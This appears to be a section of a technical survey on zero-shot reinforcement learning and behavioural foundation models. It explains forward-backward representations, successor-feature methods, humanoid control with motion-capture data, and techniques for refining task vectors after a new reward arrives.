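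*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) states its assumption about future rewards explicitly, as a prior. For a fixed set of features and a Gaussian prior, the paper finds that the policies with the best average performance are those optimal for rewards that are weighted sums of the features. So a method that receives no rewards from a designer can still depend on an assumption about which rewards are likely.

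A designer can also restrict the input to $B$. In the arcade game Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier gave $F$ the screen but gave $B$ only the player's position. This covers every reward that depends only on the player's position, whether or not it is a weighted sum, and $B$ need not describe the monsters. However, it rules out tasks such as staying close to a particular monster.

### What a small dimension loses

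Suppose the two-door agent has only one dimension, and $B$ is 1 for both food and water. The best that $F$ can do is to output 1 for both doors. If food is worth +1 and water -1, then

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}(+1)(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1)(1) = 0$$

The agent values both doors at 0, though they are worth 1 and -1. It can't distinguish this task from having no task, and more reward samples wouldn't help. Touati and Ollivier state the general rule: "Any reward uncorrelated to B is treated as 0."

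A few well-chosen dimensions can still cover many tasks. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of places where the agent can step left or right. Two features, the sine and cosine of each place's angle, are enough for the agent to reach any place on the ring. If the places are arranged like the 12 hours on a clock and the goal is at 3 o'clock, the weighted sum of the features is highest at 3 and falls steadily on both sides. The agent can therefore reach the goal by stepping toward higher sums. On a 100 × 100 grid, four such features are enough for 10,000 goals. But for a reward of 1 at both 3 and 9 o'clock, the two feature vectors are opposite and cancel, so $z$ is 0 again.

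Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. A thousand states with four actions each require 4,000 dimensions, and a continuous space requires infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal values. Scaling up a reward can be enough to produce such errors, so the result is less serious than it sounds. For example, if food is worth +1,000 and water -1,000, the one-dimensional agent still predicts 0. In practice, it matters more whether $B$ leaves out rewards that people are likely to want.

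Touati and Ollivier bound the return lost when the networks are approximate. If the error in $F \cdot B$, averaged over the data, is at most $\varepsilon$ from every starting point, the policy's return is at most $3\varepsilon r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below optimal, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 3.

In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, a small dimension $d$ mostly blurred the reward. On a four-room grid with $d = 25$, the agent often stopped right next to its goal, and the blurring was much weaker with $d = 75$. A low-dimensional approximation keeps the large-scale structure of the agent's movements and drops local detail. On a simulated robot arm and in Ms. Pacman, performance rose with $d$, and the best setting matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals. The FB agent could also reach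 a target while avoiding places they ruled out after training, or go to the nearer of two targets. They showed these abilities with example trajectories but didn't report success rates.

### The 2023 comparison

Touati and colleagues then tested FB more widely, comparing it with ten versions of universal successor features. Universal successor features cover many policies with one network but need reward features from a separate source, which differed across the ten versions. One used a random network. Others trained features to reconstruct the state, predict the next state, or identify the action taken between two states. The Laplacian version gives consecutive states similar features while keeping the features spread out overall, which on a ring produces the sine and cosine.

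The 13 tasks included reaching goals in a maze and making three simulated robots walk, run, flip or jump. The agents learned from recorded data without rewards, and the researchers repeated the comparison with data from three exploration methods. One of the ten versions could use only its own data. For each task, the agent then received 10,000 states labelled with rewards, except in the maze, where it received the goal itself. Most representations had 50 dimensions, but those for the maze had 100.

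The baseline was TD3, a standard algorithm, trained separately on each task with the same data plus rewards. FB averaged 81% of TD3's score, and the Laplacian version averaged 74%. On its best dataset, FB reached 85%. No other method did well across all the tasks and datasets, though even random features did well on the four-legged robot.

These percentages measure how well a method uses its data, so a method can score high and still produce poor behaviour. With one of the three datasets, for example, even TD3 did badly on every task for the four-legged robot. The environments were also deterministic, and Touati and colleagues describe the experiments as small-scale.

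A good description of the state can be a bad set of reward features. In the maze, the agent's coordinates $(x, y)$ describe its position perfectly, but no weighted sum of them gives a reward that peaks at a spot in the middle, just as no weight on distance could keep a robot 5 metres from a marker. Features the agent learned by reconstructing or predicting the state failed in the maze for this reason.

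Compressing one-step transitions also worked less well than compressing long-run transitions. A robot hardly moves in one short time step, so the matrix of one-step transitions is close to the identity matrix. For a thousand states, the identity matrix has a thousand equally important directions, so any 50 of them leave out 95%. Over many steps, small differences between the directions build up until a few matter most, and a small network can represent mainly those.

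### Predicting descriptions of the future

The forward-backward (FB) method learns by comparing pairs of states. Two newer methods instead train a network to predict its own representations of future states, which may be easier when the input is a camera image.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the simpler of the two. A behavioural foundation model is a family of policies that an agent learns without task rewards and then chooses among using a task vector. The paper's method, RLDP, trains an encoder $\phi$ to describe states so that a second network can predict the next five descriptions from the current one and the actions taken. This training alone makes the descriptions of different states increasingly similar, which reduces the range of rewards that their weighted sums can express.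 RLDP therefore adds a penalty that keeps the entries of $\phi$ uncorrelated. The agent then freezes $\phi$ and learns successor features and policies for random task vectors.

On 16 simulated control tasks, RLDP averaged 586 points out of a possible 1,000, compared with 576 for FB and 580 for proto successor measures, another method that learns features by predicting successor measures. An untrained encoder averaged 170. With four runs per method, the three trained methods are effectively tied. The gaps were larger on individual tasks. RLDP scored 493 and FB scored 977 when the walking robot had to flip, but RLDP led 733 to 567 when the four-legged robot had to jump.

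Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, predict the long run instead of the next few steps. Their agent has a state encoder $\phi$ and a separate task encoder $\psi$. For a robot in a building, $\phi$ might describe the joint positions it needs for walking, while $\psi$ describes which part of the building it is in. A predictor $T$ learns by reducing

$$\left\lVert T(\phi(s),a,z) - \psi(s') - \gamma\, T(\phi(s'),a',z) \right\rVert^2$$

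where $a'$ is the action that $\pi_z$ would take in $s'$. This is the Bellman equation for successor features, with $\psi$ as the features. A mirror-image loss trains $\psi$ to predict $\phi$. The policy maximises $T \cdot z$, and the agent finds $z$ for a new reward by regression on $\psi$.

Bagatella and colleagues prove that an idealised version doesn't collapse and learns a compressed form of the successor measures. Their main proofs assume that a step from one state to another is as likely as the reverse step, which is false for a robot that falls over more easily than it gets up.

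The comparison covers eight methods on 65 tasks. The control tasks below are scored out of 1,000 and use data with wide coverage. The goal tasks are scored by the percentage of goals reached and use data with narrower coverage. BYOL-γ predicts the long-run future under the policy that collected the data, and HILP learns a space where distances match travel times between states.

| Method | Control, from states | Control, from images | Goals, from states | Goals, from images |
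|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 38.0 | 41.3 |
| FB | 648 | 456 | 39.0 | 39.9 |
| BYOL-γ | 645 | 582 | 30.4 | 41.6 |
| HILP | 620 | 391 | 38.0 | 32.6 |
| RLDP | 610 | 526 | 27.1 | 39.1 |
| Laplacian | 591 | 293 | 14.8 | 30.6 |

TD-JEPA was the best or close to the best in every column, and it beat FB most clearly on control from images. When agents received positions and speeds directly, FB, which dates from 2021, was still about as good as any newer method.

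TD-JEPA did less well in another laboratory's tests. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven methods from scratch, and TD-JEPA did not lead in any of the ten domains they tested. Scores for the same method also vary widely between papers. The next table gives average scores on three robots that all three papers used.

| Robot | FB, Bagatella and colleagues | FB, Jajoo and colleagues | FB, Zheng and colleagues | TD-JEPA, Bagatella and colleagues | TD-JEPA, Zheng and colleagues |
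|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 812 | 764 | 400 | 785 | 316 |
| Cheetah | 673 | 377 | 271 | 689 | 185 |
| Quadruped | 596 | 554 | 246 | 691 | 461 |

The papers used different settings. Bagatella and colleagues tuned every method over comparable ranges and added a state encoder to all of them, while Zheng and colleagues kept settings the same across methods where they could. The differences between papers are much larger than most differences between methods within a paper, so a lead of a few per cent in one paper is weak evidence that a method is better.

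### Sorting the methods and their errors

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods by what the agent learns and whether it trains on made-up rewards. A direct method learns a single mapping from rewards to their optimal values, while a compositional method learns a component, such as a successor measure, and combines it with the reward afterwards.

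| | Trains on made-up rewards | Trains without any reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Goal-reaching agents, HILP, Functional Reward Encoding | Impossible, since optimal values depend on the reward |
| Compositional | FB | Successor features of given policies |

Functional Reward Encoding uses a neural network to turn a set of states and their rewards into a task vector. It trains on a mixture of goal-reaching rewards, weighted sums and random functions, so its designers choose the training tasks more explicitly than FB's do.

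The framework also covers how much an agent may compute once the reward arrives. Di Ventura and colleagues propose "instant extraction" as the strictest standard, under which this computation must not grow with the number of policies the agent has learned. FB meets the standard because the agent calculates one vector and starts acting. An agent that searches a list of stored policies does not, though Di Ventura and colleagues think it is unclear at what point such a search stops being zero-shot.

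One analysis divides the total error of a zero-shot method into inference, reward and approximation errors. Barreto and colleagues' 2018 bound for generalised policy improvement has terms that seem to match these: the distance to the nearest stored task, the part of the reward that the features can't describe, and the errors in the predictions.

An FB agent's errors can likewise come from different sources, which need different remedies. If $B$ gives food and water the same vector, the agent needs more dimensions or different training. If the sample of rewards is too small, $z$ will be wrong even with perfect networks. For example, if one state in 10,000 gives a reward, a random sample of 10,000 states misses it 37% of the time, and the agent gets $z = 0$. A user who knows where the goal is can avoid this by setting $z = B(\text{goal})$. $F \cdot B$ may also be a poor estimate of the successor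 measure, and then neither a better sample nor an exact description of the reward will fix the policy.

### Networks that chase each other

Zheng and colleagues argue that FB is prone to poor estimates because its training is circular. The policy $\pi_z$ depends on $F$, and $F$ has to predict where $\pi_z$ will go, so each update to $F$ also changes what it should predict. The standard proof that value learning converges doesn't apply. Zheng and colleagues say FB may still converge, but nobody has proved it.

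On a problem with three states and three actions, small enough to calculate the right answers, FB's estimates of the successor-measure ratio still had an error of about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps. There were also small but persistent errors in how the predicted values responded when every reward was rescaled or shifted by a constant, which should leave the best policy unchanged.

Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure only for the policy that collected the data. $F$ no longer takes $z$ as an input, and the next action $a'$ comes from the data. The agent then takes actions that maximise $F(s,a) \cdot z$, which gives one round of improvement over the data-collecting policy. On the three-state problem, all the errors fell below $10^{-7}$ within 40,000 steps. However, these errors are measured against an easier target, because one-step FB only has to evaluate a fixed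 policy.

A single policy improvement step may not reach the best policy, as in the chain with a side branch. On the ten benchmark domains, the benefit of more stable training outweighed this limitation. One-step FB scored higher than FB in eight domains, and its score was on average 1.4 times FB's. Much of this advantage came from the four-legged robot, where one-step FB scored 645 and FB scored 246. Other groups' FB agents scored between 550 and 600 on that robot, so the advantage may be smaller against a well-tuned version of FB.

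### Narrow data and untried actions

None of these methods can learn a skill from data that contain nothing similar. Also, when FB trains on recorded data, $\pi_z$ may choose an action in step 2 that nobody tried in that state. The network still outputs a prediction for that action, and the data cannot correct it if it is wrong. As with GPI, choosing the highest prediction favours overestimates.

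Jajoo and colleagues argue that RLDP's features avoid this problem because the encoder learns only from actions that occur in the data. In their tests on six narrow datasets of simulated running and hopping robots, RLDP beat all the other methods on five. Bagatella and colleagues independently tested an earlier version on different tasks, also with narrow data. It reached 27.1% of goals with states as input, compared with 39.0% for FB, and the two were about equal with images. RLDP's advantage may therefore be specific to the datasets that Jajoo and colleagues used.

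RLDP also removes only part of the problem, because after the encoder is trained, the agent still trains successor features with actions that its own policies choose. For the narrow datasets, Jajoo and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, as did Bagatella and colleagues. This penalty is a common precaution, but their main comparisons don't measure how much it helps.

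One-step FB is more thorough, because its successor measure uses only recorded next actions. It also penalises policies for departing from the data. Its results come from Zheng and colleagues' own experiments, where it was not the best method in any of the four goal-reaching domains with direct readings of the state.

### Hidden information

FB's guarantee assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the future. A single frame of Ms. Pacman is not enough, because it shows a monster's position but not its direction. Touati and Ollivier therefore gave their agent four frames, spaced four frames apart, so that it could infer the direction from the change in position.

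Touati and colleagues note that an agent could use a longer history in the same way. This makes the input larger, but $B$ can still be limited to the part of the situation that rewards will depend on. Four frames can show how a monster is moving, but not that the agent picked up a key several minutes ago. For tasks that depend on such earlier events, the agent would need a network that selects what to remember. The benchmarks above probably test vision much more than memory.

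### Objectives that are not totals

FB can represent more rewards than a fixed list of features can, but the objective still has to be a discounted total of rewards. Suppose a guard robot should divide its time equally between two rooms. If both rooms give the same reward, every division is equally good. If one room gives slightly more, the best policy is to stay there. No reward that depends only on the robot's current room makes an equal division better than all others.

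The successor measure can still help, because it predicts how much time each policy will spend in each room. If $z_A$ is the task vector for a reward of 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere, then $F(s,a,z) \cdot z_A$ is the time that $\pi_z$ will spend in room A. The robot could use this to compare policies and pick the one that divides its time most evenly. If one policy divides its time 8 to 2 and another 2 to 8, choosing between them by a coin toss each day gives 5 to 5 on average, although each day is uneven.

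This requires a search over policies when the task arrives, so the policy can't be extracted instantly. A designer could instead include in the state the time since each room was last visited, and reward the robot for going where it hasn't been recently, but the state would have to be changed before training. The benchmark tasks in these studies all use ordinary rewards or goals, so they don't test either solution.

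### Long tasks

Discounting makes distant goals hard to distinguish. With $\gamma = 0.98$, a goal worth 1 that is 200 steps away has a value of about 0.018. A step towards it and a step away from it differ in value by only 0.0007, so even a small prediction error can send the agent the wrong way. For a goal 20 steps away, the difference is 0.027, nearly 40 times as large.

In Bagatella and colleagues' tests, scores fell as tasks got longer. When a four-legged robot navigated mazes, FB reached 73.0% of goals in the medium maze and 36.8% in the large one, while TD-JEPA reached 70.4% and 57.2%. HILP succeeded 74.2% of the time on tasks with one block and 20.0% on tasks with two. Length is probably not the only reason for the drop on the block tasks, since two blocks also have many more possible arrangements.

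An agent can shorten the problem by heading for a waypoint $w$ under one policy, $\pi$, and then switching to another, $\pi'$. It doesn't have to learn a new successor measure for the combination. Counting the present state as a visit, and writing $M(s,w)$ for visits to $w$ from $s$, the average discount on first reaching the waypoint is

$$p = \frac{M^{\pi}(s,w)}{M^{\pi}(w,w)}$$

The agent then removes the part of the old future that comes after the waypoint and substitutes the new one:

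$$M^{\pi \to \pi'}(s,X) = M^{\pi}(s,X) - p\,M^{\pi}(w,X) + p\,M^{\pi'}(w,X)$$

The three-state chain provides a check. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the old policy's discounted visits from state 1 are (1, 0.5, 0.5), and from state 2 they are (0, 1, 1). Suppose the agent can now stop in state 2 and stay there, which gives (0, 2, 0) from that state. The discount $p$ is 0.5, so the switched policy's visits from state 1 are

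$$(1, 0.5, 0.5) - 0.5\,(0, 1, 1) + 0.5\,(0, 2, 0) = (1, 1, 0)$$

This is right because the agent spends one step in state 1 and all later steps in state 2, and the weights of those later steps sum to 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 1.

The formula is exact for a finite set of states, but a trained agent has only estimates of $M$, and dividing one estimate by another can magnify their errors. The agent also needs a way to choose waypoints. In continuous space, a waypoint has to be a region, and the agent's future may depend on where it enters that region. In the comparisons above, the agents followed a single task vector throughout each task, so those scores don't show how much switching would help.

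## Humanoid control and correction after a new reward arrives, 2023 to 2026

Most robots in the benchmarks so far have few joints, so an agent that moves them at random soon finds useful movements. A human-like body is much harder to control. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated humanoid that needs 69 numbers for each action, 30 times a second. Nearly every combination makes it fall, so random exploration gives an agent almost no experience of walking.

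### Many ways to lie on the floor

Tirinzoni and colleagues trained the forward-backward (FB) method on this body without any other guidance. It averaged 24 points on 45 reward tasks, while agents trained separately for each task averaged 250. It reached none of 50 target poses and couldn't follow any recorded human motion. It had learned to get roughly upright but not to stay upright.

METRA, which rewards skills for ending up far apart, did even worse on the reward tasks, with 6 points. Its skills made the humanoid fall over and then lie still in different positions. These skills satisfied METRA's own objective well, so optimisation had not failed. Two ways of lying on the floor can differ as much in joint angles as lying down differs from walking, and they are much easier to learn than walking.

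When the researchers restricted METRA's features to the velocity of the pelvis, the skills travelled in different directions instead. METRA's original experiments had produced a moving humanoid without this restriction, but they used camera images of a coloured floor and a two-dimensional learned space. Tirinzoni and colleagues suspect these choices also favoured travel. If so, the design of the agent's inputs, rather than its reward, had already given it a preference for moving around.

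### Motion capture and a discriminator

Tirinzoni and colleagues' method, FB-CPR, adds 8,902 motion capture clips, about 29 hours, to FB training. The clips record people's body positions during movements such as walking, dancing and throwing. They don't include task labels, rewards or the joint commands that would reproduce the movements.

The method first gives each clip a task vector, by averaging the output of the backward network $B$ over the clip's $n$ frames:

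$$z_{\text{clip}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(s_i)$$

Apart from scale, this is the vector FB would calculate for a reward given equally in every state of the clip. The policy with this vector should therefore visit the same states as the person.

A discriminator $D(s,z)$ then learns to tell two kinds of pairs apart. One kind is a state from a clip with that clip's vector, and the other is a state that policy $\pi_z$ visited with the vector $z$ it was following. The agent earns an extra reward of

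$$\log \frac{D(s,z)}{1 - D(s,z)}$$

If the discriminator gives an 80% probability that a pair came from a clip, the reward is 1.39. At 50% it is 0, and at 10% it is -2.20. A separate network $Q_D$ learns the expected discounted total of this reward, and the policy for each $z$ is trained to maximise

$$F(s,a,z) \cdot z + \alpha\, Q_D(s,a,z)$$

where $F$ is the forward network and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight. The agent collects its own experience in the simulator, 30 million steps in all, using task vectors from clips, from single states and from random draws.

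Tirinzoni and colleagues tested several parts of this design. Without $z$ as an input to the discriminator, the agent followed motions less accurately but did about as well on reward tasks. Leaving out $F \cdot z$ made the agent worse at both, so FB does more than label clips. They also trained an FB agent on all the experience an FB-CPR agent had collected, without the discriminator or any new interaction. It did much worse than FB-CPR, even though its data contained plenty of human-like movement.

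### Tests against specialists

The main tests covered 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 motion clips held out from training. The specialists in the table trained separately on each reward, pose or clip. ASE, an earlier method, also combines skill discovery with motion data.

| Test | FB-CPR | ASE | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per episode | 151.7 | 105.7 | 249.7 |
| Target poses reached | 48% | 22% | 98% |
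| Held-out motions followed to the end | 83% | 40% | 94% |

FB-CPR's scores are averages over five runs, while those for the reward and pose specialists are the best of five, so the comparison slightly favours the specialists. Increasing FB-CPR's size from 25 million to 288 million parameters raised its three scores to 179.9, 66% and 84%.

These tests also compared planning with FB-CPR, which relies on stored predictions. A planner with access to the simulator scored 178.5, more than the standard FB-CPR model, but took at least 30 minutes to produce ten seconds of movement. FB-CPR took about 12 seconds, including the time to calculate the task vector. When the planner used a learned model instead of the simulator, it earned only 3% of the specialists' reward on a set of standing and walking tasks, probably because the model's errors built up over each simulated run.

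Fifty people then watched pairs of videos, one of FB-CPR and one of a specialist, without knowing which was which. On reward tasks, they chose FB-CPR as the more human-like 83% of the time and the specialist 4% of the time. For target poses, the figures were 69% and 6%. The raters also thought both agents succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks, although the specialists earned far more reward. These results are good evidence that motion data make movement look natural, but they provide little evidence about FB itself because the specialists had no motion data.

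### A preference that no later reward chose

FB-CPR's training objective contains two preferences. One is expressed by the task vector, which a user can change whenever a new reward arrives. The other is a preference for human-like motion, weighted by $\alpha$, which training builds into every skill. Therefore, even with perfect networks, the policy for a new reward is not the best one for that reward alone.

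For example, a robot might reach a target by throwing itself forward, for a task value of 10, or by walking, for a task value of 9. If $Q_D$ is -20 for throwing itself and 0 for walking, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the totals are 8 and 9, so the policy walks. A user who cares only about speed would prefer the throw but can't remove the penalty by changing the task vector.

The preference is useful when a reward doesn't fully specify the behavior. Tirinzoni and colleagues gave the example of a running task that rewarded high speed in any direction. A specialist trained on rewards this vague moved in completely unnatural ways, while FB-CPR ran forwards. They think FB-CPR did so because most people in the clips run forwards. That default would suit most users, but anyone who wanted the robot to run backwards would have to specify that in the reward.

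The clips also affect which tasks the agent does well. FB-CPR got 87% of the specialists' reward on ordinary locomotion but 48% on crawling and 16% on a handstand. Tirinzoni and colleagues say it has trouble with tasks far from the motion data, especially movement on the ground. The data seem to help even there, since on the eight crawling tasks the scores Jajoo and colleagues list average 75 for FB-CPR, 26 for their own method, RLDP, and 11 for FB. Tirinzoni and colleagues had removed clips in which people interact with objects, and FB-CPR can't handle objects or find its way around a room.

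### A physical humanoid

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted FB-CPR to the Unitree G1, a real robot with 29 powered joints. They did all the training in simulation, using 40 several-minute motion recordings converted to fit the robot's body.

A simulator provides the exact position and speed of every part of the body, but the robot's sensors don't. Li and colleagues therefore gave the policy only the robot's sensor readings and a short history of readings and actions. The networks that evaluate the policy could use the full state because they are needed only during training. The researchers also varied the simulated masses, friction and sensor noise, and added penalties for behaviour that could damage the hardware, such as pushing a joint to its limit. These penalties are another built-in preference, which a user can't remove by changing the task vector.

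As in FB, the model computes the task vector for a reward by averaging the reward times $B$ over a sample of states, and the vector for a pose by applying $B$ to it. To follow a motion, the model computes a new vector at every step by summing $B$ over the next few frames.

Sampling makes the vector for a reward slightly random. Different samples for the same arm-raising reward produced visibly different movements, which could be useful to an animator. In simulation, however, a few samples for a reward for standing still produced very poor policies.

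All the large-scale measurements come from simulation. The robot's model was 2.5% worse at following motions, 10.7% worse at reaching poses and 25.9% worse on rewards than an idealised version that had full information and no variation in the physics. Moving the robot's model to a different simulator changed its scores by less than 7%.

Li and colleagues tested a single model qualitatively on the robot. The robot danced, turned while walking, held a series of poses and got up after being pulled to the ground. It also walked backwards with its arms raised when given the sum of a walking reward and an arm reward. These demonstrations show that the skills can transfer to hardware, but not how often the robot fails.

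### Why the first task vector can be poor

Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) found in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* that these families of policies often contain a better policy than the one the first task vector selects. The cause may lie in the features, the sample of rewards or the trained networks, which must learn the best behaviour for every possible vector at once.

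To separate these causes, Sikchi and colleagues searched for a better vector over three million training steps, using three models trained on recorded data. Some searches used the true reward, and others used the model's reconstruction of it, $\phi(s) \cdot z_r$, where $\phi$ are the features and $z_r$ is the first task vector. On the recorded data, searching with the reconstructed reward could improve on the first policy, so part of the problem was imperfect training. Searches with the true reward did consistently better, so the reconstruction had also lost useful information about the reward. When the agent collected new experience, searching with the reconstructed reward sometimes made the agent perform worse than before. They suggest that the reconstruction is less accurate in states that the recorded data don't cover.

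This test couldn't be run on FB-CPR, which has no recorded dataset of the same kind. Every FB-CPR policy also balances the task against looking human, so the policy that earns the most from a given reward may belong to a vector other than the first.

### Searching near the first vector

Sikchi and colleagues propose two ways to find a better vector. Both start from $z_r$ and leave the policy network unchanged. The vector has at most a few hundred entries, while the network has millions of parameters.

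ReLA splits the value of a policy into a part that the model can already predict and a remainder:

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = \psi(s,a,z) \cdot z_r + Q^{\pi_z}_{r - \phi \cdot z_r}(s,a)$$

where $\psi$ are the successor features. The remainder is the value of whatever the reconstructed reward left out. A small new network learns it from the rewards the agent receives, and the agent adjusts $z$ in the direction that raises the total.

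LoLA searches for a better vector without training a new network. It draws several vectors close to the current one, runs each from the same starting state for 100 or 250 steps, and adds the model's prediction of later reward. It then compares each total with the average of the others. If three vectors score 10, 12 and 17, they differ from the average of the other two by -4.5, -1.5 and +6, so the search moves towards the third vector and away from the first.

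The researchers tested both methods on 19 simpler control tasks and on the 45 humanoid rewards. After 20 episodes, LoLA had improved the first policy by about 10% on the simpler tasks and 40% on the humanoid. With more episodes, the gains reached 10 to 30% on the simpler tasks and 40 to 50% on the humanoid. ReLA ended up about as good as LoLA on the simpler tasks, but in one environment it first got noticeably worse. LoLA improved steadily throughout.

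LoLA benefits from being able to return the simulator to any state and try again from there, which a physical robot could not do. Its use of the model's predictions seems to matter less. The tests used a discount factor of 0.98, so a prediction 100 steps ahead counts for 13% of its value, and one 250 steps ahead for 0.6%. Removing the predictions made only a small difference, whereas starting from a random vector instead of $z_r$ made the search much slower.

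Sikchi and colleagues also tried the usual approach of retraining the whole policy network. The humanoid agent lost its skills within a few updates and did not regain them quickly. Searching over task vectors avoids this loss because every vector selects a policy the model learned in training, so the search also can't produce a policy outside that set.

### Identifying the reward while acting

Sometimes nobody can provide the sample of rewards that the first vector requires, for example when the reward is a person's reaction to what the robot has just done. An agent could collect enough rewards by acting at random, but a humanoid doing so would spend most of the time falling over.

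Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, use the model's own policies to explore. Their method, USF-UCB, keeps a running estimate $\hat z$ of the reward weights, fitted by regression, and a matrix $V$ that records how much data it has on each feature. At every step it follows the policy whose vector maximises

$$\psi(s,z) \cdot \hat z + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sqrt{\psi(s,z)^{\top} V^{-1} \psi(s,z)}$$

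The first term is the reward the policy should earn if the estimate is right. The second term is large when the policy would visit features the agent knows little about, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

In an example with two rooms, the features record which room the agent is in. The agent has spent nine steps in room A and one in room B, and estimates their rewards at 0.5 and 0.2 per step. Adding one to each count keeps the regression stable and gives $V$ diagonal entries of 10 and 2. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 1, staying in A scores $5 + \sqrt{100/10} \approx 8.2$ and staying in B scores $2 + \sqrt{100/2} \approx 9.1$, so the agent tries B. After three more steps there, if the reward estimate hasn't changed, B's score falls to about 6.5 and the agent returns to A.

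Bagot and colleagues tested this as a proof of concept on a 9 × 9 grid. Finding the best vector by gradient ascent was unstable, probably because the network overestimated some predictions, so they compared a handful of random vectors instead. Random search may not work as well in the hundreds of dimensions a humanoid needs. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so it can replace a missing sample but can't recover anything the features leave out.

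### Correcting with old data

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, look for a better vector without running new episodes. Their method, ZOL, estimates the ratio between how often a policy would visit each situation and how often that situation appears in the old data. If a policy would spend 40% of its time in the kitchen and 10% of the data was recorded there, kitchen records get a weight of 4. A weighted average of the recorded rewards estimates the reward the policy would receive.

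A trained FB model already contains these weights. For a state $s$ and action $a$ in the data, they are approximately

$$w_z(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, W_z \cdot B(s,a)$$

where $W_z$ is the average output of the forward network over starting states. ZOL adjusts $z$ to raise the weighted average, with penalties for extreme weights and for moving far from the first vector.

Substituting the formula into the average of $w_z r$ over the data gives $(1-\gamma)\,W_z \cdot z_r$, the model's own prediction of how policy $\pi_z$ would do on the reconstructed reward. ZOL also centres the rewards and keeps the weights positive, which complicates the formula but adds no new information about the environment. The search can therefore help when $z_r$ selects a badly trained policy and the model predicts that a neighbouring policy would do better, but it can't recover a distinction that $B$ leaves out. ReLA and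 LoLA can overcome this limitation because they measure the true reward in new episodes.

Asadulaev and colleagues report improvements over FB-CPR on the simulated humanoid and over other models on standard control tasks, especially long ones. ZOL poses no risk to hardware, so it would be sensible to try it before a search on a real robot.

### Supplying some rewards in advance

Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few attempts, without changing its networks. The agent adapts quickly to rewards like those in training, but designers have to supply a wide range of them. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines meta-learning with zero-shot reinforcement learning in a method called MetaBFM. The agent trains on the rewards designers can supply and also learns a family of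 policies without rewards. On a new task, it can explore, follow what it learned from the supplied rewards, or infer a task vector.

Grigsby and colleagues report that this method matches ordinary meta-learning on familiar kinds of reward and also handles unfamiliar ones. However, it has to be part of training from the start, whereas the other methods work with an already trained model.

| Method | What stays fixed | What the agent learns for the new reward | Data it needs |
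|---|---|---|---|
| ReLA | The policy network and successor features | A task vector and a small value network | New episodes, up to 300 in the tests |
| LoLA | All networks | A task vector | A few dozen new episodes, with resets to chosen states |
| USF-UCB | All networks | An estimate of the reward weights | Rewards received while acting, with no labelled sample |
| ZOL | All networks | A task vector | Old data labelled with the new reward, and some starting states |
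| MetaBFM | All networks, after training with some rewards | An estimate of the task from its recent history | Several attempts at the task |

### When the body or the world changes

These repairs are designed for a new reward. A heavier load or a slippery floor can make the stored predictions wrong for every task vector, and a different body can make the policies unusable. FB-CPR's policies output 69 numbers but the G1 needs 29, so Li and colleagues had to train a new model.

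Searching over task vectors can still help with smaller changes, provided the search measures actual outcomes. Li and colleagues fixed a 4 kg weight to the G1's torso and had it stand on one leg. With the first vector, the robot lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. With a better vector found by searching in simulation, it balanced for more than 15 seconds. In another test, optimising a sequence of vectors for a leap on a surface with different friction cut the tracking error by about 29%.

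In the balance test, the user still wanted the same pose, but the vector that achieved it was no longer the one that represented it. The vector was now a means of steering behavior, much like the option keyboard's vector for disliking both coffee and food. ZOL and USF-UCB would be less reliable here because they choose vectors using predictions that assume the old dynamics.

Training under many different conditions can prevent an agent from adapting to new rewards. Grigsby and colleagues demonstrate this on a grid whose cells can be rearranged, so that moving right from the same cell leads to different places in different arrangements. Models trained on one arrangement adapted to new rewards, while models trained on several failed. If going left reaches the goal in half the arrangements and going right reaches it in the other half, an agent that doesn't know which arrangement it is in predicts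 the same value for both moves.

A separate network estimates the dynamics by turning the latest states and actions into a short description of current conditions. It learns by inferring which action led from one state to the next and by predicting a summary of the next state. The model then treats this description as part of the state.

The test used a simulated G1 that had to follow recorded motions in varying wind and gravity. The table gives the average error in joint position, so lower is better.

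| Model | Conditions within the training range | Conditions outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without varying wind and gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Trained with them | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Trained with them, plus a description of the conditions | 121.5 | 145.9 |

Within the training range, the description recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost through varied training. Outside that range, varied training reduced the error by 43.1, and the description reduced it by another 5.7.
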